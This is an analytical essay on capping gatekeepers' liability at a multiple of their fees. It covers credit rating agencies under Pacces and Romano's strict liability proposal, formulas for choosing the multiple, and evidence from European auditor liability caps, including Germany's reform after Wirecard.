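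The multiple can be calculated for credit rating agencies. These agencies grade bonds and companies by how likely they are to default, and the companies they grade usually pay them. A company can approach several agencies and pay for the most flattering grade, which encourages agencies to grade too generously. Pacces and Romano (2015), in *A Strict Liability Regime for Credit Rating Agencies*, propose that an agency should pay whenever a bond or company it has rated defaults, whatever grade it gave and however carefully it worked. The payment would be the agency's fee divided by the highest probability of default within that grade.

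Suppose 100 companies each pay a fee of 1, the ratings cost nothing to produce, and each company has a 1 percent chance of default. If the agency places them in a grade whose highest default probability is 1 percent, it collects 100. One company defaults, the agency pays 1 ÷ 0.01 = 100, and it breaks even. If it rates them too generously, in a grade with a maximum of 0.5 percent, the same default costs it 1 ÷ 0.005 = 200, and it loses 100. If it rates them too harshly, in a grade with a maximum of 2 percent, the default costs it only 50, but some companies will refuse to buy such a poor rating, so the agency profits only if fewer than 50 of them leave.

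The result holds for other numbers too. An agency that rates n companies for a fee c each collects nc. If a share q of them default and the grade's maximum default rate is p, the agency pays nq × c/p, which leaves it with nc(1 − q/p). This is zero when defaults match the predicted maximum and negative when they exceed it. In their fuller model, Pacces and Romano count the fee after subtracting the cost of rating, so an accurate agency covers its costs.

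The multiple therefore varies with the grade. In the authors' examples, the agency owes about 1,670 times its fee for a very good grade, where the highest default probability is 0.06 percent, and about 31 times its fee for a much lower grade, where it is 3.2 percent. An agency risks far more money relative to its fee when it expresses great confidence, and the government doesn't have to choose the multiple.

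Pacces and Romano call this payment a cap, but it is the amount owed rather than an upper limit. They do not tie it to bondholders' losses, and they regard it as a secondary question whether investors receive the money or the state collects it as a fine. Partnoy's complaint about harm seems to apply in full. Pacces and Romano argue in defence that most of the losses would have occurred even without a rating, so an agency that had to pay for all of them could not recover the cost through its fees. They want only to make it unprofitable to understate the risk. Where a rating also predicts the share of their money that investors would lose in a default, they would scale the payment by the ratio of the actual loss to the predicted one.

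Coffee's rule would still involve litigation over whether the client made a material misstatement. A default trigger avoids this because a default is much easier to establish, and the rating formula then fixes the amount. Coffee, whom Pacces and Romano quote, expected that the risk of an enormous mistaken judgment would press auditors to settle weak claims. A cap reduces that pressure, but if the multiple were the amount owed rather than a ceiling, it would encourage weak claims over small errors, because a trivial misstatement would be worth as much to the plaintiff as a serious one.

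### Opting out and surviving a crisis

No agency can predict defaults perfectly, so Pacces and Romano let each one reduce its exposure. An agency publishes a number α between 0 and 1 with each rating, and its payment on default becomes α times the fee divided by the grade's maximum default probability. α is 1 if the agency announces nothing, and an agency that chooses 0 owes nothing. In the example, an α of one half would cut the payment from 100 to 50 if the ratings were accurate, and the agency would lose money only if defaults exceeded twice the predicted rate.

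This resembles Partnoy's disclosed percentage and has the same weakness. Pacces and Romano expect agencies to compete by offering a high α, because investors will trust a rating more when the agency has money at stake. But they acknowledge that agencies have always opposed liability for their ratings. They also expect α to fall, possibly to zero, where investors get regulatory benefits from holding highly rated bonds, such as banks being allowed to hold less capital against them, because buyers who want those benefits do not care whether the rating is accurate. Pacces and Romano would therefore require a minimum α before any rating could have legal effect, and otherwise leave the choice to the agency. The same condition would suit other gatekeepers whose approval carries legal benefits, since their customers may care more about getting approval than about how carefully the gatekeeper checks.

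A recession could bankrupt even an accurate agency by causing many defaults at once. For ordinary corporate bonds, Pacces and Romano would limit strict liability to three months after the agency issues or confirms a rating, which is about how often agencies review ratings they have placed on watch. An agency could then adjust its ratings as conditions worsened. They note that around the financial crisis, American business bankruptcies rose by 44 percent in 2007 and 54 percent in 2008, but never by more than 19 percent from one quarter to the next.

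Three months would not be enough for structured finance products, which bundle many loans together and can default in large numbers within a short time. For these products, a public authority would compare predictions with results at the end of each year. The agency would owe nothing unless defaults in a grade had exceeded the grade's maximum. If the authority declared a financial crisis, it could extend the comparison back over several years. In the proposal's example, an agency predicts 10, 9, 8, 7 and 6 defaults in five successive years, and the actual numbers are 9, 8, 7, 6 and 10. The agency fails the test for the fifth year but passes over the whole period, because both totals are 40. The longer test rewards agencies that were cautious during the boom.

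The formula works only for a gatekeeper that states a probability and gives the same grade to enough clients for the results to be meaningful. Rating agencies do both, but auditors approve accounts without stating the chance that the accounts are false. By the same formula, Coffee's illustrative multiple of ten is modest. A rating agency would owe ten times its fee on a grade that allowed for one default in ten, and few investors would buy shares if they thought that one set of approved accounts in ten was fraudulent.

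### Defining the fee

Any rule that uses a fee multiple has to define the fee, and Partnoy warns that gatekeepers will try to minimize the figure. He asks whether revenue is gross or net, which expenses the gatekeeper may deduct, and what happens when its income from a client is volatile. Most of these difficulties call for careful drafting and do not count against the multiple itself. The simplest choice is the gross amount billed, because the parties could dispute every permitted deduction. Where companies already disclose what they pay their auditors, the statute can adopt the disclosed figure, so an auditor could not claim a lower one after a fraud.

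Coffee bases the cap on the gatekeeper's highest annual fees from the client in recent years. This handles one of Partnoy's examples, in which a gatekeeper receives small payments for several years and then a very large one at the time of the fraud. The large payment sets the cap, as it should, because it may be why the gatekeeper acquiesced. But "recent" needs a definition. Suppose an auditor bills $3 million in the year a fraud begins, but only $1 million a year by the time the fraud is discovered five years later. A three-year period counted back from discovery would miss the $3 million. The period should instead run from the first false statement the gatekeeper approved to the discovery of the fraud, which would also include a reward the client paid after the approval. For a first-year client, the statute could use the full contract price, so that a fraud discovered in the second month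 does not produce a cap based on two months' fees.

A client is often a group of companies, and a large audit network consists of separate firms in different countries. If the base included only what the audited company paid the firm that signed the report, the cap could be lowered by having the client's parent company pay the bill or a sister firm of the auditor do the lucrative consulting. The statute should count everything that any firm in the gatekeeper's network receives from any company under common control with the client. It should also make the network liable for the damages, because otherwise a small local firm could face a cap based on other firms' fees and be unable to pay.

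Consulting is the most important item because, on Partnoy's averages, including it more than triples the cap, from $13 million to $45 million. Coffee's measure, all revenue from the client, would include it. When the European Commission sought views on reforming auditors' liability in 2007, one of its four options was a cap based on a multiple of the audit fees alone, according to *Limiting Audit Firms' Liability*. Another option used the market value of the audited company, which is closer to a measure of potential harm. Audit fees are easier to identify, and a cap based on them does not grow because an auditor has done unrelated work. But such a cap leaves out the income that Coffee blamed for much of the acquiescence of the 1990s, and it gives firms a reason to charge little for the audit and recover the money through consulting. If the cap is meant to deter acquiescence, it should be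 based on fees for all services.

The definition must also cover payments under every contract between the parties. Aber Law Firm's *Limitation of Liability Clause* describes a commercial dispute over a cap that referred to sums "under this Agreement". One company had paid the other about $1.6 million under a separate services agreement, and none of it counted towards the cap. A gatekeeper could exploit similar wording in a statute by splitting its work between several contracts. The definition should include payments in shares or other non-cash forms, valued on the day the gatekeeper receives them. It also needs a minimum in dollars, because a gatekeeper that charges nothing would otherwise have a cap of zero.

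## Setting the multiple

Once the statute defines the fee, the legislature has to choose the multiple. Coffee offered ten as an example, and Partnoy asked whether ten was fair but didn't propose a way to calculate the number. The formulas below are new. They give the lowest multiple that makes acquiescence unprofitable and the highest at which honest gatekeepers would not lose money at current prices.

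### The minimum that deters acquiescence

Let F be the client's annual fee and m the multiple, so the gatekeeper owes at most mF. Let p0 be the chance that it ends up paying after honest work, and p1 the chance after acquiescence. Assume that investors lose more than the cap, so any payment equals mF, and that the gatekeeper cares only about average outcomes.

A gatekeeper that refuses to acquiesce may lose the client and k years of fees, worth kF. If it acquiesces, it keeps the client but raises its chance of paying damages of mF from p0 to p1. Refusing is cheaper when (p1 − p0)mF exceeds kF, or equivalently when m exceeds k/(p1 − p0). If three years of fees are at stake and acquiescing raises the chance of paying by 30 percentage points, m must exceed 3/0.3, or 10.

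The fee cancels out, so an auditor that earns $10 million a year from a client and an inspector that earns $10,000 need the same multiple if k and the probabilities are the same. At a multiple of ten, the inspector would never owe more than $100,000, but it has only $30,000 of business to protect. A small fee therefore does not by itself defeat this kind of deterrence. The minimum multiple is much more sensitive to the other two quantities, as the table shows.

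| Years of fees at stake (k) | p1 − p0 = 10% | p1 − p0 = 30% | p1 − p0 = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 3.3 | 2 |
| 3 | 30 | 10 | 6 |
| 5 | 50 | 16.7 | 10 |

The fee cancels out only if the statute's definition of it covers all the income the gatekeeper fears losing. If the cap counts only the audit fee but the auditor would also lose its consulting income, the multiple has to be about 35 instead of 10 on Partnoy's averages. Three years of audit and consulting income are worth $13.5 million, while the audit fee is $1.3 million.

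Counting k in whole fees is a cautious assumption. A firm that can quickly move its staff to other clients loses only the profit on the work. At a profit margin of 20 percent, three years of fees are worth 0.6 of a year's fee to the firm, so any multiple above 2 is enough. But a single partner often makes the decision, and Langenbucher notes that gatekeeper liability may do too little to deter individuals inside the firm. Suppose a partner's pay falls by 30 percent of any fees the firm loses but by only 5 percent of any damages it owes. To deter that partner, the multiple has to be six times as large, rising from 10 to 60. Requiring firms to recover part of the damages from the partners responsible would be more practical.

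Partnoy also asked whether the multiple should vary with interest rates. It should, because the gatekeeper receives the fees years before it pays the damages. If the client pays at the start of each of the three years and the damages fall due after five, the minimum multiple is about 11.3 at an interest rate of 3 percent and 13.6 at 8 percent. If the gatekeeper also owes interest on the capped amount from the date it gave its approval, the minimum stays between 9 and 10 at either rate, so the legislature does not have to keep revising the multiple.

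The statute must also specify whether one cap covers the whole fraud or each year's false approval has its own. Separate caps would triple the maximum liability for a three-year fraud, so the multiple could be a third as large.

### Penalties based on gain and on harm

A fee multiple is a penalty based on the wrongdoer's gain. Partnoy's principle that the expected penalty should equal the expected harm comes from Gary Becker's 1968 article on the economics of crime. In theory, a penalty based on either gain or harm can deter an act that does more harm than good, because a penalty equal to the harm then also exceeds the gain. The two penalties differ in their effects when courts or legislatures make mistakes.

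Polinsky and Shavell (1993), in *Should Liability Be Based on the Harm to the Victim*, give the example of an act that earns a person $1,000. If a court slightly underestimates the gain and orders payment of $950, the person keeps $50 and goes ahead, whether the victim loses $2,000 or $200,000. A penalty based on harm is much safer, because a court would have to underestimate a harm of $200,000 by more than 99 percent before the act became profitable.

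They also calculate the effect across a population of one million people, whose gains and the harms they cause are each spread evenly from $1 to $100. The people know in advance what mistakes the court will make, and they pay only if the court judges that the harm exceeds the gain. With no mistakes, society gains $16.665 million from the acts that go ahead. If the court can be wrong by up to $1 about both gain and harm, that figure falls by 32 percent when penalties are based on gain and by less than 1 percent when they are based on harm. Even if the court can be wrong by up to $25 about harm but only $1 about gain, the figure falls by 35 percent with penalties based on gain and by 4 percent with penalties based on harm.

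The fee multiple has the same weakness. Suppose the legislature sets m at 10.5 because it believes that three years of fees are usually at stake, when the real figure is four. For a client paying $1 million a year, acquiescing costs the gatekeeper $3.15 million on average and preserves $4 million of business, so the gatekeeper acquiesces however much investors stand to lose. If it had to pay for the whole harm from a $400 million fraud, acquiescing would cost it $120 million on average. Even if a court undercounted the loss by nine-tenths, acquiescing would still cost more than the business it preserved.

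Partnoy's percentage scheme keeps little of the advantage of a harm-based penalty. At 5 percent, with three years of fees at stake, acquiescing is unprofitable for the gatekeeper only if the harm exceeds 200 times the annual fee. Any harm-based penalty also loses its advantage once the harm exceeds what the gatekeeper can pay.

A legislature that prefers a fee multiple can allow for error by setting it well above the estimated minimum. Knowingly approving false accounts has no social value, so deterring it too strongly does no harm. But a high multiple also raises what honest gatekeepers may have to pay, since they are sometimes liable too.

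### The multiple needed for care

The multiple needed to make a gatekeeper take enough care depends on H, the harm that investors would suffer. If H exceeds the cap, which is the multiple m times the fee F, the gatekeeper bears only mF/H of the harm. With a fee of $1 million, a multiple of ten and a possible harm of $10 billion, it bears one thousandth. A $50,000 test that lowers the chance of failure by one in 10,000 is then worth $1 million to society but only $1,000 to the gatekeeper, less than the test costs.

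The gatekeeper will run this test only if the cap exceeds $500 million ($50,000 divided by one in 10,000), or 500 times the fee. It will run every test that is worth its cost to investors only if the cap equals the harm, which is 10,000 times the fee.

The shortfall in checking can cost investors far more than the missing work would have cost. Suppose each additional $100,000 of checking halves the remaining chance of failure. Under the $10 million cap, the gatekeeper stops at a 2 percent chance, because halving it again would save only $100,000 in expected damages. Investors would want ten more rounds, which would cost $1 million and cut their expected loss from $200 million to about $200,000. Real checking is unlikely to stay this effective for ten more rounds, but the first few would save investors many times what they cost.

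Cunningham considers rewards, in addition to liability, to encourage gatekeepers to do their job well. A reward increases the incentive to take care without raising the damages that honest gatekeepers might owe. But it has to be very large to make up for a low cap. The $50,000 test finds something in only one case in 10,000 and saves the gatekeeper $1,000 in expected damages, so the reward for a discovery would have to be at least $490 million. A regulator could get the same result by requiring the test, which costs $50,000.

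### The maximum at current prices

Honest gatekeepers also pay under strict liability, because careful work misses some frauds. Let F be the fee, m the multiple, p0 the chance that an honest gatekeeper pays damages, and u its profit before damages as a share of the fee. If the gatekeeper cannot raise its price, it loses money once its expected damages, p0mF, exceed its profit, uF. The multiple can therefore be at most u/p0. With a profit margin of 20 percent and a 1 percent chance of paying damages, the maximum is 20.

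This is also the multiple that Pacces and Romano's formula produces for a rating agency that predicts defaults accurately.

In the base example, any multiple between 10 and 20 deters acquiescence without driving honest gatekeepers away. Such a range exists only if k/(p1 − p0) is less than u/p0, or equivalently, if (p1 − p0)/p0 is greater than k/u. In this example, (p1 − p0)/p0 is 30 and k/u is 15.

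A gatekeeper that acquiesces knows that its client is fraudulent, so under strict liability p1 is the chance that the fraud comes to light and leads to a claim. After honest work, the gatekeeper pays only if the client is fraudulent anyway and the fraud comes to light. If frauds are equally likely to come to light in both cases, p0/p1 is the share of honestly approved clients that are fraudulent. At current prices, a workable multiple requires that share to be below one in 16. In the base example it is one in 31.

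If the share were one in ten and p1 were still 31 percent, deterring acquiescence would take a multiple of about 10.8. Honest gatekeepers would lose money at any multiple above 6.5, so unless fees rose, no multiple could deter acquiescence and also let them break even.

Detecting more fraud does not remove this conflict. If regulators doubled the chance of detecting a fraud, p0 and p1 would both double, and the workable range would fall from between 10 and 20 to between 5 and 10. The legislature could choose a lower multiple, but the maximum would still be twice the minimum, leaving the same relative room for error. The range widens when gatekeepers let fewer frauds through or when the law excuses some gatekeepers that worked carefully but still missed a fraud. For example, a defence that succeeded in half of honest failures would raise the maximum from 20 to 40 and leave the minimum almost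 unchanged.

### What happens when fees rise

Gatekeepers that could raise their fees would soon pass the cost of liability on to their clients. But under Coffee's rule a higher fee also raises the cap, so each increase creates more liability that the gatekeeper has to charge for. At a multiple of ten and a payout probability of 1 percent, a $100,000 surcharge adds $1 million to the cap and $10,000 to expected damages, so the gatekeeper has to add a further $10,000 surcharge, and so on.

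Let c be the cost of the work, including a normal return to the gatekeeper's owners. The fee F that just covers cost and expected damages satisfies F = c + p0mF, so F = c/(1 − p0m). The table gives the results for work that costs $800,000, with dollar amounts in millions.

| Multiple | Fee | Cap | Expected damages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.889 | 8.9 | 0.089 |
| 20 | 1.0 | 20 | 0.2 |
| 50 | 1.6 | 80 | 0.8 |
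| 90 | 8.0 | 720 | 7.2 |

At a multiple of ten, the fee rises from $800,000 to about $889,000, which few clients would refuse to pay. At a multiple of 50, it doubles to $1.6 million. Investors get the extra $800,000 back on average as damages, but all clients pay the higher fee, and only investors in the few clients that fail receive damages.

At a multiple of 100, each extra dollar of fee adds a dollar of expected damages, so a higher fee brings the gatekeeper no closer to covering its costs until the cap reaches the full harm. Damages then stop rising, because the gatekeeper never owes more than investors lost. If the harm is $10 billion, the gatekeeper would have to charge about $100.8 million for $800,000 of work, so no workable fee exists at that multiple.

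A gatekeeper can price its service under any cap written in dollars. With an $80 million cap, it would charge $1.6 million, the same as with a multiple of 50. Doubling the dollar cap would raise the fee to only $2.4 million, while doubling the multiple would make the service impossible to price. Small errors therefore matter more as the multiple approaches 1/p0, and a legislature that is unsure of p0 should keep the multiple well below that level.

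The calculation assumes that the cap is based on fees from the client that failed, as in Coffee's proposal. Huang instead treats Coffee's penalty as a multiple of the gatekeeper's total annual revenue, and objects that every honest client would then increase the penalty for missing one wrongdoer. That would be a serious defect in a cap based on total revenue. If a firm had 100 clients, each paying $1 million a year and each with a 1 percent annual chance of causing a payout, it would face one payout a year on average. With a 20 percent margin, it would earn $20 million before damages, so it could bear a penalty of only 0.2 times its total revenue.

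### Charging risky clients more

A gatekeeper that suspects a client is risky would normally charge it more. Partnoy objects that a fee multiple makes this harder, since a higher fee also raises the gatekeeper's exposure to that client. With a cap set as a percentage of damages, the gatekeeper can raise its fee without owing more if the client fails.

Gatekeepers often have some information about the risk of fraud. Partnoy points out that accountants who cannot detect a fraud may still see signs of one, such as the warnings Ernst & Young received about HealthSouth. He also cites a 1993 paper by Ronald Dye as evidence that accounting firms consider expected liability when they set their prices.

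Under the formula, with a multiple of ten, a client with a 1 percent chance of causing a payout pays about $889,000 for work that costs $800,000. A client with a 5 percent chance pays $1.6 million. If the cap had stayed at the first client's $8.9 million, the riskier client would have paid about $1.24 million. The link between fee and cap therefore adds roughly $360,000 to its bill. Coffee's rule makes pricing by risk more expensive, but still possible for clients below a certain level of risk.

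That point comes when p0 reaches 1/m. At a multiple of ten, gatekeepers will refuse any client they think has at least a 10 percent chance of causing a payout, and at a multiple of 50 they will refuse any client above 2 percent. Coffee wanted gatekeepers to turn away clients that were too risky, and the multiple determines how much risk is too much. A high multiple would shut out young companies with poor records as well as fraudulent ones.

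Under Partnoy's scheme, a gatekeeper worried about a client can instead accept it and agree to a lower percentage. This keeps the client in the market but gives the weakest protection to the investors who need it most, though the disclosed percentage would at least warn them.

### When honest clients leave

Gatekeepers often cannot tell which clients are risky and have to charge them all the same price. *Gatekeeper Liability* (Hamdani 2003) analyses the consequences. A wrongdoer may gain more from certification than an honest client does and so be willing to pay more for it. A price rise can then drive out only honest clients, not the wrongdoers legislators might expect it to keep out. Langenbucher lists three possible results in Hamdani's analysis: honest clients leave while the number of wrongdoers stays the same, the market unravels altogether, or liability has no effect on the market.

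All three can occur in a single example. Suppose 1,000 clients want certification, and the work for each costs $800,000. Twenty are fraudulent, and ten of those will cause a payout, so p0 is 1 percent. Of the 980 honest clients, 300 would pay up to $850,000, another 300 up to $930,000, and 380 up to $1.05 million. The fraudulent clients would pay far more.

At a multiple of five, the fee is about $842,000 and every client stays. At a multiple of ten, it is $889,000 and the first 300 honest clients leave. The same ten payouts are now spread over 700 clients, which raises the fee to $933,000, and the next 300 honest clients leave. With 400 clients left, the fee is $1.07 million, and the remaining honest clients leave too. The market then collapses, because only the 20 fraudulent clients remain and no fee can cover a 50 percent chance of paying out ten times that fee. If the last 380 honest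 clients had been willing to pay $1.5 million, the process would have stopped at 400 clients, after 600 honest companies and no fraudulent ones had left.

Hamdani also recognises that liability has an opposite effect, because it gives gatekeepers a reason to monitor their clients and prevent misconduct. In the example, if another $20,000 of checking per client reduced the ten payouts to two, the fee at a multiple of ten would be about $837,000, and nobody would leave. Gatekeepers would want to do this checking because it would cost $20 million in total and save them about $70 million in damages. Whether the market collapses therefore depends largely on how well gatekeepers can find wrongdoers once they have a reason to look.

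The multiple also depends on whether clients can do without certification. The law requires listed companies to have an audit, so a company that refuses to pay for one must leave the stock exchange, which would cost most companies far more than a higher audit fee. Voluntary certification is more fragile because a client can stop buying it.

Huang describes another form of adverse selection, in which clients bargain over how closely the gatekeeper scrutinizes them. In Huang's example, an honest firm gains $500 from going public, and a fraudulent one gains $1,000 while costing investors $800. An auditor who cannot tell them apart offers each firm no scrutiny for $400, light scrutiny for $250 or close scrutiny for $210. The price falls because closer scrutiny reduces the damages the auditor expects to pay. The honest firm chooses light scrutiny, and the fraudulent firm chooses none. If damages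 rise to 120 percent of the harm, the honest firm switches to close scrutiny, which costs more than it is worth, and the fraudulent firm still pays to avoid scrutiny.

Huang uses this result to argue that the larger penalties Coffee wants could make matters worse. But in the example, the auditor is assumed to sell an exemption from scrutiny at a price suited to an average client, even though only the fraudulent firm wants to buy one. A sensible auditor would treat the request as a warning. If legislators doubted that gatekeepers would be this sensible, they could require a minimum level of checking that no client may pay to avoid.

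### Effects on the client's own care

Higher fees may also make clients more careless. Economists studied this effect among lenders after American courts and statutes had exposed some banks to the costs of their borrowers' pollution. In *How Liable Should a Lender Be?* (1995), Rohan Pitchford modelled a lender that finances a firm too poor to pay for an accident and cannot observe how careful the firm is. A lender that must pay for the harm demands a larger repayment when no accident happens, because after an accident the firm has nothing left. The owner then gains less from avoiding an accident and takes less care. Full lender liability can therefore cause more accidents than partial liability. Marcel Boyer and Jean-Jacques Laffont, in *Environmental Risks and Bank Liability* (1997), likewise found that partial liability is generally better when a bank cannot observe everything that matters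 about its borrower.

The same thing can happen with a gatekeeper's fee. Suppose the owner of a small company has $10 million in it and would lose everything if it failed. Precautions costing $400,000 would lower the chance of failure from 10 percent to 5 percent, which is worth $500,000 to the owner, so the owner takes them. If the company has to pay a gatekeeper $3 million to cover expected liability, the owner has only $7 million left to lose. The precautions are then worth $350,000, and the owner skips them.

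This argument supports some limit on liability even for a gatekeeper rich enough to pay the full damages. It is weak for large companies, whose audit fees are tiny compared with what their owners and managers stand to lose. It is also weaker for gatekeepers than for lenders that cannot see what the borrower does, because a gatekeeper can check the client's precautions and charge less to clients that take them. It matters most for clients that have little capital and do dangerous work.

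### The limit set by the gatekeeper's assets

A gatekeeper with assets worth A can lose at most the smaller of mF and A, so raising the multiple above A/F does not increase deterrence. A firm with $4 million in assets and a client paying $1 million a year faces an effective multiple of four, even if the statute sets a higher one. In the base example, this firm would acquiesce.

Liability deters a gatekeeper from acquiescing only if its own assets exceed k/(p1 − p0) times the fee from its largest client, or ten times that fee in the base example. Insurance cover counts towards this amount only so far as the gatekeeper itself ends up bearing the cost. A legislature that sets a multiple should therefore set a matching capital requirement.

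A firm with many clients may have to pay for several failures in the same year. Suppose it has 100 clients, each paying $1 million and each with a 1 percent chance of causing a payout in a given year. At a multiple of ten, each failure costs the firm $10 million, so $30 million would cover three. If the failures are independent, the chance of more than three in a year is a little under 2 percent. The chance is much higher if a recession exposes many frauds together, so the capital requirement should allow for such a year.

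Liability can also stop deterring a firm that is still in business. Once a gatekeeper faces claims large enough to bankrupt it, further damages cost it nothing, and it has a strong incentive to keep its remaining clients happy. The regulator needs the power to suspend the firm, or to put another firm in charge of its audits, before those claims reach judgment.

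## What existing caps on auditors and inspectors show

Several European countries cap the damages an auditor can owe, and some ship inspectors limit their liability to a multiple of their fee. These limits offer some evidence of how a cap affects insurance, competition and the quality of checking. But they all apply to gatekeepers that are liable for negligence, so a careful auditor in these countries expects to owe nothing. Under Coffee's strict liability rule, a careful auditor would sometimes have to pay.

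### European caps and the change after Wirecard

By 2008, five of the European Union's 27 member states had a statutory cap on auditors' liability. The table gives the amounts listed in the European Commission's *Impact assessment* (2008).

| Country | Cap on an auditor's liability |
|---|---|
| Austria | €2 million to €12 million per audit, rising with the size of the audited company |
| Belgium | €3 million per engagement for unlisted companies, €12 million for listed ones |
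| Germany | €1 million per audit for unlisted companies, €4 million for listed ones |
| Greece | Five times the annual pay of the president of the Supreme Court or, if higher, the auditor's total fees in the previous year, per breach |
| Slovenia | €150,000 |

None of the five used a multiple of the fees from the client that failed. Greece came closest, with a cap equal to the auditor's fees from all clients. Under strict liability, a cap that high would allow a heavy penalty, because the firm in the earlier example, with 100 clients and one payout a year, could bear no more than 0.2 times its total revenue per payout.

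A fixed cap amounts to a different multiple of the fee for each client. Under Germany's €4 million cap, an auditor that earned €100,000 from a listed company could owe up to 40 times its fee. An auditor that earned €1.3 million, roughly the average American audit fee in Partnoy's figures, could owe up to about three times its fee. One that earned €20 million could owe up to a fifth of its fee. Replacing a fixed cap with a fee multiple would therefore shift liability from the auditors of small companies to the auditors of large ones.

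The fixed caps are also very small compared with investors' possible losses. In September 2006 the median company in Germany's main share index was worth about €17.3 billion, so a 5 percent fall in its share price cost shareholders €865 million. An auditor that owes at most €4 million bears less than half a percent of that loss. If avoiding damages were its only motive, it would run a test only when the test saved investors more than 200 times its cost. Yet the European Commission reported that German investors had no concerns about the cap, which had existed in some form since 1931. Either something other than damages kept German audits at an acceptable standard, or investors could not tell what the audits were missing.

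Germany changed its cap on auditors' liability after the payments company Wirecard collapsed in June 2020. About €1.9 billion of the cash Wirecard had reported did not exist, and Ernst & Young had approved its accounts for years. A 2021 law amended section 323 of the German Commercial Code, raising the cap for listed companies from €4 million to €16 million for ordinary negligence and removing it for gross negligence. For most unlisted companies, the cap is now €1.5 million for ordinary negligence and €12 million for gross negligence. The €16 million cap is less than 1 percent of Wirecard's missing cash, so the larger change is the unlimited liability for gross negligence.

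An exception for gross negligence would probably cover cases like Andersen's audit of WorldCom, where the auditors identified the most likely method of fraud and then didn't test for it. Investors could recover in full without proving that the auditor knew of a false entry. A legislature could add the same exception to Coffee's rule, with strict liability up to the cap and unlimited liability above it for gross negligence. But the parties would then argue about fault in every large case, which strict liability was supposed to prevent.

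The European caps provide no evidence on whether a fee multiple would deter acquiescence, because acquiescence is intentional and the caps do not protect intentional misconduct (in Slovenia, the court decides whether to disregard the cap). Removing the cap for such conduct can itself be a strong deterrent. In the base example, the auditor protects $3 million of business by acquiescing and has a 31 percent chance of having to pay. Suppose investors lose $100 million and can prove that the auditor knew in one in ten of the cases where it pays. The expected uncapped damages are then $3.1 million, which is enough to make acquiescence unprofitable however low the cap is in the other cases. If investors lose only $20 million, the figure is $620,000, which is not enough to deter the auditor on its own. The exception therefore deters best when the fraud is large and the auditor has enough assets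 to pay.

### Insurance and the largest claims

The Commission worried mainly that a single lawsuit could destroy one of the four big audit networks. Ewert and the consultancy London Economics examined that risk for the Commission in *Study on the Economic Impact of Auditors' Liability Regimes* (2006). They used surveys of audit firms, companies and institutional investors, along with interviews, company accounts and insurance records.

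At the end of October 2005, large audit firms in the EU faced 16 actual or potential claims of more than $200 million each, five of them over $1 billion. Commercial insurance would have covered less than 5 percent of some of the largest claims. Insurers had withdrawn after heavy losses. Between 1981 and 1992, claims outside the United States came to 266 percent of premiums.

Once its insurance runs out, an audit firm has few assets to sell, so the partners have to pay from their incomes. Representatives of the big networks suggested that partners would tolerate a pay cut of 15 to 20 percent for three or four years, but would leave in large numbers if it were larger. On that basis, Ewert estimated that the four largest British firms could each survive paying between €170 million and €540 million beyond their insurance, depending on the firm and the size of the cut. The networks had a reason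 to appear fragile, because they wanted protection from lawsuits. But the American firm Laventhol halved its partners' pay in April 1990, after several large awards against it, and had filed for bankruptcy by November.

These estimates suggest that a fee multiple also needs an absolute ceiling. At a multiple of ten, a client that pays €17 million a year exposes its auditor to damages of up to €170 million, which on the lowest estimate is the most that the weakest of the four firms could pay. The cap would therefore protect auditors least when their largest clients fail, and fear of such failures prompted the reform.

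Belgium offers the clearest evidence on insurance. Insurers had ended the single policy covering the country's whole audit profession because of rising litigation, and Belgium introduced its caps in a law of December 2005 largely to bring them back. According to the European Commission, the insurers renewed the policy at no higher cost and raised the cover from €1.9 million to €3 million for audits of unlisted companies and €12 million for audits of listed ones. Investors suing a small audit firm could therefore have recovered more after the reform, even though the firm's liability was now capped, because the insurance covered damages that the firm could not have paid itself.

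The biggest firms did not benefit. The Belgian members of the four networks said their premiums had not changed, which the Commission attributed to other countries not following Belgium's example. A national cap does not bind a foreign court, so the auditor of a multinational company can still face unlimited claims abroad.

Strict liability would also cost more to insure than the Belgian system. Suppose careful work still leaves a 1 percent chance each year of a failure that reaches the €12 million cap. The auditor's insurer would then expect to pay €120,000 a year for each such client under strict liability, but nothing under an accurately applied negligence rule. The Belgian insurers' willingness to return therefore shows that they value a known maximum, but not that they would cover strict liability at the same price.

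### Whether caps weakened audits

If liability caps make auditors less careful, countries with caps should have worse audits. Ewert tested this by looking at accruals, the accounting entries that record income and expenses in a different period from when the cash moves. Managers can use accruals to flatter their results, and a good auditor should limit this. Ewert found no sign that a cap affected such manipulation. A separate analysis found no robust difference in companies' cost of capital, which should be higher if investors distrust the accounts.

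Both results are weak evidence that caps are harmless. Only a few countries had caps, and those countries differ from the rest in many other ways. Accruals also reveal only some kinds of deception. A company that invents both its sales and the cash from them, as Wirecard did, can report accruals that look normal. According to the study, audit quality has many other aspects, but little information exists about them.

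In the surveys, most audit firms thought that a limit on their liability would not change how markets viewed the accounts they approved, and most companies thought it would not affect audit quality. Most institutional investors expected quality to suffer. Auditors know more about the work but would gain from a cap, while investors, whom audits are meant to protect, see the work only from outside, so neither group's opinion can replace a comparison of actual failures.

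Caps also seem to have had little effect on which clients auditors accept. Firms in countries with unlimited liability were only marginally more likely to refuse a client, or resign from one, because of the risk of being sued. This is somewhat reassuring about whether auditors would abandon clients under a negligence rule, but strict liability would give them more reason to turn risky clients away.

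In the survey, 83 percent of audit firms in the big four networks and 70 percent of smaller ones said they charged more for riskier audits. But 87 percent and 77 percent said competition prevented them from charging for the full risk. The answers were much the same in countries with and without caps. If auditors cannot fully charge for the liability they already have, they may also be slow to pass on the cost of strict liability. A legislature would then be wise to start with a multiple that honest firms can afford at current prices, which in the base example means no more than 20. Competition should limit fees less over time, because strict liability would raise every firm's costs at once.

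Supporters also hoped that caps would bring smaller firms into the market for large audits. Ewert compared market concentration across countries using the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squares of all audit firms' market shares and is higher when a few firms dominate. For audits of each country's 20 largest listed companies, caps made no significant difference. For audits of the 50 largest, concentration was significantly lower on average in countries with caps.

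There is little evidence for that second finding. The figures the European Commission reprinted cover the 50 largest companies in each country, and only two of the countries have caps, Germany at 1,600 and Greece at 1,528. The 13 countries without caps average about 2,470, but two of them, France at 1,480 and Poland at 1,576, score about as low as the countries with caps. France has required listed companies to hire two auditors since 1966, which gives smaller firms a share of the work without any limit on liability. Rules like this could easily explain a difference that depends on two countries.

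Ewert concluded more broadly that the level of a cap matters more than its form. A high cap gives the big networks a reason to do good work but leaves smaller firms afraid to audit large companies, and a low cap does the reverse. A fee multiple only partly avoids this conflict. With a multiple of ten, a smaller firm would risk at most €2 million on a client that pays €200,000, but up to €50 million on its first client that pays €5 million.

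### The fee multiple in the European debate

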